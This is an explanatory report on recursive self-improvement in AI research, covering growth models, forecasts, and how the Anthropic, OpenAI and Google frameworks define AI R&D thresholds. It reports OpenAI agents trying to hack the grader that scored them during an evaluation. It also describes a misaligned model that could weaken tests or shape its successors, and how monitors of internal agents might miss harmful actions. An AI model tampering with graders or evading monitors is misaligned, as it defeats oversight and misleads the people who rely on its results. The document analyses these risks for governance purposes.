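# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold: definitions, early-warning levels and safety reviews of internal deployment

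## What recursive self-improvement means and why companies set thresholds for it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The leading AI companies already do this to some extent, using their models to write code, run experiments and check results to help develop the next models. Several have also published policies that define when the practice becomes dangerous enough to call for extra precautions. The research and engineering that makes AI models more capable is called AI R&D (Google calls it ML R&D, for machine learning).

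People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a wide sense, for the process, and a narrow sense, for its end point, which explains some apparent disagreements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used the wide sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that RSI was "starting to happen" across the industry. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, used the narrow sense, also called full RSI, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without any human intervention. The process can be under way while full RSI is still some distance off.

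### From code completion to full RSI

Code completion is at the modest end of the range. An engineer types the first line of a function that loads training data, the model proposes the next ten lines, and the engineer keeps or deletes them. The engineer makes every important decision, and the model mostly saves them typing.

Agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, take over more of the job. As Transformer explained in *When AI starts writing itself*, a lot of AI research consists of patiently adjusting the settings of a training run, running thousands of tests and comparing the results. A researcher might ask an agent which of twenty settings trains a small model best. The agent writes the script, starts twenty runs, reads the results and reports the answer. The researcher still chooses the question and has to decide whether to believe the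 answer.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors without people doing the work, remains hypothetical. For example, a company's system might find that the current model is weak at long proofs. It would devise a training method to fix the weakness, train a successor, test it and deploy it. The successor would then start developing its own replacement.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, grades AI involvement in a task from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work records, and Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude worked at AL4 for 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less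 than 1% in February, and at AL5 for none of it. These figures are the company's ratings of its own work, and they measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A team could give a quarter of its tasks to a model and finish no sooner if the slow tasks remain.

Progress could also speed up a great deal while humans are still in charge, and this possibility matters more for anyone writing a threshold. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, raised it in a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of the dangers from its models. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains how this could happen. A company hands a good share of its coding and experiments to its model, so the next model arrives sooner,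 does more of the work, and brings forward the one after that. This loop can begin while humans are still involved, so a threshold set at full automation may come too late.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of where such a loop could lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

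The middle step follows from the definition, but "unquestionably" rests on an assumption. Good gave no reason why one better design should keep leading to another, or why the sequence should be fast. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for things that intelligence doesn't quickly supply, such as chips, electricity and the running time of experiments. Good also had to assume that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine. His only support for this was a guess that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

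The best recent evidence on the assumption is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, they found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year. It would be unfair to Good's critics to treat this as settling the matter.

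The finding covers one year at one company, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It gives some support to Good's assumption in the short run but is little evidence of where the loop would level off.

### Frameworks, internal deployment and safety cases

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and six of the twelve listed automated AI R&D or self-improvement as a threat.

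Most of these policies rest on commitments of the form "if a model has this capability, then we will have these safeguards". The company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. It sets a capability threshold at what a model would need to be able to do to make that path possible, then tests its models against it. The safeguards are security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on use, such as monitoring and training the model to refuse certain requests. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to hold back. Nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

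In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, after evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic's policy that year treated AI R&D the same way, requiring new security measures for a model able to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, NBC DFW reported in *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic has since moved the AI R&D threshold to the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

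Companies can and do rewrite these promises. Obsolete complained that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge to define the next safety level before it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels work. Version 3 of the policy, from 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

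Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, whether or not it releases that model to the public. It can be very large. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The models used internally can also be well ahead of the public ones. METR's assessment covered three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the company had released.

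A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For those 30,000 agents, the claim might be that they cannot do serious damage to the company's research. The argument might be that a monitor checks every action before it takes effect, as Anthropic says happens. The evidence is harder to provide. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August, which could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. A reviewer would want to know how often the monitor catches harmful actions planted by testers.

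### Three routes to harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's skill at AI research as a risk factor that makes other dangers worse, through misalignment, misuse and what Google calls structural risks. The skill doesn't hurt anyone directly, in the way that instructions for making a pathogen might.

Misalignment means that a model acts towards ends its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that helps to build its successor may write the training code, select the data or grade the results. It could therefore weaken a test that would have exposed it, or train the next model towards the same unintended ends. No model is publicly known to have done this to a successor. The nearest evidence is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei stressed that the agents also tried to hack the "grader"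 that scored their performance. The evaluation did not involve model training, but tampering with the grader is the behaviour one would worry about in a system that trains other systems.

The misuse risk is that someone steals a model that speeds up AI research and uses it to help build stronger models, without the original developer's safeguards. Google therefore recommends tighter security for its AI research thresholds than for its weapons and cyber thresholds. But it expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. The thief would also need a great deal of computing power.

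The structural worry is that progress might move faster than society can respond, even without theft or a misaligned model. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as quoted by Transformer, warned of a burst of gains that could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, points out that perhaps a few dozen top human researchers now drive the biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them. No one knows how much this would speed up progress, and projections differ by more than an order of magnitude. Research based on interviews with AI researchers gives a factor of between two and 20, and Davidson has suggested that far larger jumps are possible. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which many years of progress fit into months. Even a twofold speed-up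 would leave regulators and safety testers with half the time they have now.

### Why this threshold is unlike those for weapons and cyberattack

The usual concern with biological weapons is that an outsider will get access to a model and misuse it, so the natural time for a check is just before release, with good security until then. For AI R&D, a check at that point can come too late, because the model can start work on its successor as soon as the company deploys it internally. Two of the routes to harm, misalignment and excessive speed, are possible from that day.

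Google's rules reflect this. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google requires deployment safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level only before external deployment. When a model reaches an ML R&D threshold, Google also requires this before "high-risk internal deployment", and a safety case has to support the decision to deploy. The contrast isn't absolute, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any capability at its "Critical" level, including weapons and cyber capabilities, and the Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation, with no release involved.

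The company is also the main user of the dangerous ability, which affects both the safeguards and the evidence it can use. Training a model to refuse requests is a sensible defence against would-be bomb makers, but a company that wants its model to do AI research is unlikely to train it to refuse that work. Its remaining options are to monitor the model, limit what it can access, or go slower. Google reasons that criminals may try harder than its own testers to draw out a weapons capability, so tests for that capability have to err on the side of caution. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into ML R&D than it does, so there it can also look at how much its own research has sped up.

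That leaves the best evidence with the party that has the most to gain from carrying on. Anthropic argued in September 2026 for narrowing the gap between what the labs know and what the public knows, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*. Two months later it redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

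### The position in December 2026

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on benchmarks since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though CNA notes that METR called this share uncertain. The speedup is already close to the bottom of the range that researchers gave for automated AI research, even though humans still direct the work. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later in November Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis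 of expected progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These could take the form of a waiting period before a new model may work on its successors. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

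## Choosing the milestone to forecast

Forecasting when recursive self-improvement (RSI) will arrive requires first deciding what would count as its arrival, a question thezvi raises under the heading "Time until what?" in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In a July note for METR (2026), two researchers pointed out that, besides the wide and narrow senses, some people reserve the term for a feedback loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

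Most current forecasts concern one of four milestones: AI that automates coding, AI that can replace a whole research staff, progress at twice the old rate, and self-sustaining acceleration. A company could reach any of these without reaching the next, and could reach some out of order.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined the group's coding milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This comparison is a better test than the share of code that AI writes, because a model could write 95% of the code and still miss the milestone if work stalls without the other 5%.

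A company with an Automated Coder might still need its researchers to decide which experiments deserve computing time, notice when a result is too good to be true, and drop ideas that aren't working. Forecasters call this skill research taste. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common observation that agents can now contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. An agent might find a dozen small savings in a training program within a week and then almost nothing for a month, because the next big saving needs a new idea.

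The research-staff milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Of the four milestones, SAR is the closest to full RSI. The update also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. TED-AI therefore covers white-collar work in general, well beyond AI research.

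Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't by itself make research faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call AI R&D automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. If a company replaced a thousand researchers with AI that did the same work at the same cost, it would progress at the same pace. To speed up, it would need more or better research effort. A company might also keep its researchers long after it could do without them, because of regulation or because it was slow to change.

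A doubling of the rate of progress measures results, regardless of who does the work, and is the milestone closest to Anthropic's own threshold. It can happen while humans still run the research, and Anthropic seems to have more or less reached it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's 1.9-fold estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on the period used as the baseline. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

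The cause of a speedup also matters, since a company could double its pace by spending more money. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, as METR tentatively guesses, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Lifland and colleagues use that figure.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, even with no growth in staff, computing power or any other outside input. A doubled rate of progress doesn't imply this. If a new coding agent doubles a company's pace in January and the pace is still double in December, the company got a large one-off boost but no acceleration after it. Conversely, every improvement could make the next one come faster while humans still do a third of the work.

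### A growth model of AI research

Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on two opposing forces. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham and colleagues represent these forces with a general model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

Let A be the level of AI software. More exactly, it is algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when a model of a given ability needs less computing power to train. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. Let R be research effort. Then:

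growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It may well be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further progress gets harder as the software improves.

If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort, because 4^0.5 = 2. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The same arithmetic explains why, since a 1.7-fold speedup in progress takes almost three times the effort.

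While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire and equip them, and the A^(−β) term keeps pulling the growth rate down. Now let AI do the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ/β is greater than 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If β is 1 instead, the ratio is 0.5, and each doubling cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was. The AI does all the research in both cases, but in the second the growth rate falls toward zero as A rises. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not rule out this second case.

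Even a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion in the strict sense, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. With β at 0.25, if the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take about 10 and the one after that 8.5, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), such growth is impossible unless the time needed to complete one feedback loop rapidly approaches zero, and each loop includes the time a company needs to train a model before it can help with the next one. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time, which would still be dramatic.

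### Estimates of λ/β

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but we can estimate their ratio. If A has grown at a steady rate, the effect of rising effort must have cancelled the effect of harder problems, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of ln(3)/ln(3) = 1, exactly on the borderline. Their paper also lists several other estimates of software progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that efficiency rises tenfold a year when the whole process of making a model is counted, which would give a ratio of 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest training runs and 1.5 for small ones, which would give 0.8 and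 0.4.

A range of 0.4 to 2.1 is compatible with anything from self-improvement that dies out to a rapid take-off. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. The published estimates are that staff numbers at the leading companies grow two- to threefold a year, and no public data show how much those companies spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, the true ratio is lower than these figures suggest.

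### Compute as a second input

So far the model has included research effort as a single input, but AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Adding more researchers would therefore help little if there were too few chips to run their experiments.

Suppose research effort combines AI labour L and experimental compute E, so that R = L^0.5 · E^0.5. If L rises in proportion to A while E stays fixed, doubling A multiplies research effort by only about 1.41. Growth then accelerates only if 0.5 × λ/β > 1, which means λ/β must exceed 2. Only the highest of the estimates above is greater than 2.

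This formula still lets extra labour make up for some of the missing compute. But if every experiment needs a fixed number of chips, extra labour soon adds nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

In practice, companies keep adding compute. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites data showing that total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. More chips can keep the acceleration going, but it is then not self-sustaining in the strict sense, because it depends on the company buying them. Cunningham and colleagues model a wider loop in which better models bring in revenue, and companies use the revenue to buy chips and the chips to build better models. They expect this loop to run more slowly than the software loop.

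The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which would look just like the start of self-sustaining acceleration until it stopped.

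AI might instead get steadily better at narrow, easily checked tasks such as optimising code, and improve much more slowly at everything else. Acceleration could then be real inside an AI company but hard to see in the wider economy. METR acknowledged a related weakness in its estimate, since its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement.

METR found that no major bottleneck should stop progress over the next year. Infobae reports that METR said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

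### Why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak

In the simple model, research effort rises one for one with software quality. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and break the loop into three links, which they multiply together:

(λ/β) × (how much research effort rises with AI capability) × (how much AI capability rises with software efficiency) > 1

Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Historically, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added about 6.5 points. Assuming that better software works the same way as more compute, the last link is 6.5. With λ/β at 1, the middle link has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would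 have met the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one had made its research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well short of 15%. Multiplying the three links together gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs.

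The fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people rating their own productivity, and human labour is only one part of research effort. Correcting for either would make the estimated loop even weaker.

Other corrections would strengthen it, though. If λ/β were 2.1, as the tenfold estimate of software progress implies, the required gain would drop from 15% to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The 9% figure is also an average over the period since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that recent ECI points must have added more than earlier ones.

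In the July note, two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2027.

### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters greatly overrate how much AI contributes to its own improvement. According to his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, records of real work inside AI companies show models succeeding 80% of the time only on short tasks, about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor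 of more than 100.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would not matter much if it closed quickly. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. OpenAI's real-world figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the middle link in the calculation above is weak and strengthening only slowly, and the loop would be far from sustaining itself.

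This is a serious problem for anyone predicting that AI will soon replace a research staff, because research projects last weeks or months and an AI researcher would have to complete them. It is less of a problem for the claim that the pace of progress has doubled, because a researcher can hand out a hundred 15-minute jobs to AI in a day, throw away the twenty that fail, and may still work much faster.

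In response, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam blames Anthropic for redacting the evidence that might settle the question, and his criticism seems fair.

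### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the most detailed, and they have moved a lot this year. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a simple method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that zero means no benefit, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate.

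Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028. Starting instead from Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, about 1.04, pushes the date to spring 2030. The AI Futures Project got similar dates by extrapolating time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete) and company revenue. Its model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead cut to 60% to allow for factors the model left out.

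METR's November report changed the group's minds. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

All of the November update's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. Extrapolating research taste gives July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own uplift gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when fitted to METR's estimate. These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement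 is weaker evidence than it appears.

Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss it.

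An earlier panel was much more cautious. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
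| Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
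| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| METR's 2025 panel | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 |

Some of the apparent disagreement about RSI comes from describing different milestones. Amodei can be right that RSI is starting, and METR that progress has nearly doubled, even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

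Among the dated forecasts, the choice of milestone explains less than one might expect. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 and give the much broader TED-AI roughly even odds before 2028, so they place the two milestones only months apart. When a forecast was made can matter more. In April, Kokotajlo forecast a later date for an Automated Coder than he did in November for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build.

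Some of the disagreement is real, since Thezvi and the AI Futures Project forecast the same milestone in the same month and still differ over whether it is more likely than not in 2027. The forecasts from METR's 2025 panel differ much more from theirs, but the panel answered a different question fifteen months earlier. METR's report has since moved Lifland's own median by about three years, so timing may explain much of that gap. The AI Futures Project's assumption that no one deliberately slows development could explain some more of it. Most of what remains probably comes from differing views on how strong the feedback loop is and whether benchmark gains will carry over to real work.

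## Defining the threshold in a safety framework

A company that writes a poor threshold into its safety framework may have no duty to act when it should, or may have promised something it can't deliver. A threshold can describe an ability, such as replacing the research staff, or an effect, such as doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written thresholds of both kinds, with different baselines, numbers and consequences.

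### Anthropic's two routes

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways to meet the AI R&D threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of improvement in AI capabilities, and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

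"Double" is easy to misread because AI progress compounds, so Anthropic explains it in a footnote. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then rises ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. A developer that achieves the 81-fold rise in one year has doubled its rate of progress. An 18-fold rise in that year would equal only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress.

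The doubling is easier to see on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a ninefold rise corresponds to about 14 points and an 81-fold rise to about 29.

The example also shows how much AI must contribute to double the rate of progress. If the developer can't buy chips any faster, its compute still triples, so its algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81), which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. In the growth model with λ at 0.5, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the research effort. Anthropic is right to warn that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

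To meet the threshold, Anthropic's rate of progress has to be double both of two baselines. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by this expected rate. The second baseline is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

Suppose the fastest of those earlier stretches brought 14 ECI points a year, and Anthropic thinks it would now gain only 8 without AI because the easy discoveries have run out. If it gains 16 points a year with AI, its acceleration factor is 2, but it is barely going faster than before, so it hasn't met the threshold of 28 points a year, twice the earlier rate.

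The wording on cause is less clear. Anthropic need only find it plausible that automation, as opposed to extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This low standard of proof suits a question that is hard to settle. But if the doubling is measured against the progress Anthropic would expect without AI, then AI accounts for all of it by definition, and the plausibility test is redundant. METR's figures put the total speedup at 1.9, but this stricter reading would count only the part due to AI alone, which they imply is about 1.7.

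Anthropic also doesn't specify whose capabilities it means. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, so a drafter should decide in advance whose capabilities count.

### OpenAI's and Google's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. The High level is based on uplift to researchers rather than the rate of progress. A model reaches it when it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024.

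A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, as long as the pace holds for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 sped up to four weeks, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so a newer version may have replaced the 2025 wording.

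Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google reaches "acceleration level 1" when using a model to speed up AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A model reaches "automation level 1" when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

Both levels leave a lot to interpretation. Google puts no number on "substantially" and doesn't specify the historical period. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model that could replace a small group tuning data filters would reach the level on the first reading, but might be years from reaching it on the second. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by referring to its entire research staff.

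| Threshold | Ability or effect | Baseline | Numeric bar | Do forecasts count? | Proof of cause | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability | All its research scientists and engineers | Cost within 5 times | Not mentioned | Not needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned safety measures; outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports; delay only in two situations involving competitors |
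| Anthropic, acceleration | Effect | Expected rate without significant AI help, and fastest sustained rate without it | 2 times both | Yes | Automation plausibly a substantial cause | As above | As above |
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers | Its researchers in 2024 | None | No | Model must give the help | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Stronger security controls |
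| OpenAI, Critical (research agent) | Ability | Human researchers, implied by "superhuman" | None | Not mentioned | Not needed | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical (speed) | Effect | Progress in 2024 | 5 times, for several months | No | Model must cause the speedup | As above | As above |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Effect | "Historical rates" | None | No | Speedup must result from AI use | "The appropriate governance function" | Security level 3; safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment |
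| Google, automation level 1 | Ability | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | Roughly equal cost | Not mentioned | Not needed | As above | Security level 4, recommended for the whole field; safety case as above |

### Where the wordings give different answers

Suppose AI triples the speed of a company's progress while human researchers still run the work. This would meet Anthropic's threshold, and it would be hard to argue that a tripling isn't substantial enough to meet Google's. It would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold unless the company also had a superhuman research agent.

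Suppose a system could replace the whole research staff at eight times the cost. Neither Anthropic nor Google would have met its replacement threshold. OpenAI might well have reached its Critical threshold, because it sets no limit on what its research agent may cost. A cost limit is sensible, since a company is unlikely to hand its research to a system it can't afford to run. But if running costs halved the next year, Anthropic would meet its threshold even if the system had become no more capable.

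A company might also be confident that its progress will double by next spring, though it hasn't yet. Only Anthropic's acceleration route covers this case, while Google uses separate alert thresholds for approaching capabilities. Anthropic soon relied on the word "expect" in a filing of 10 November, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes.

### What the companies have to do

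OpenAI has the strictest written rule. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard, so it largely controls how long the halt lasts.

The rule has had one test so far, in cybersecurity, where the wording is almost the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, Free Press Journal reported. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally classified the model as Critical and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. The pause covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI decided when its safeguards were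 good enough.

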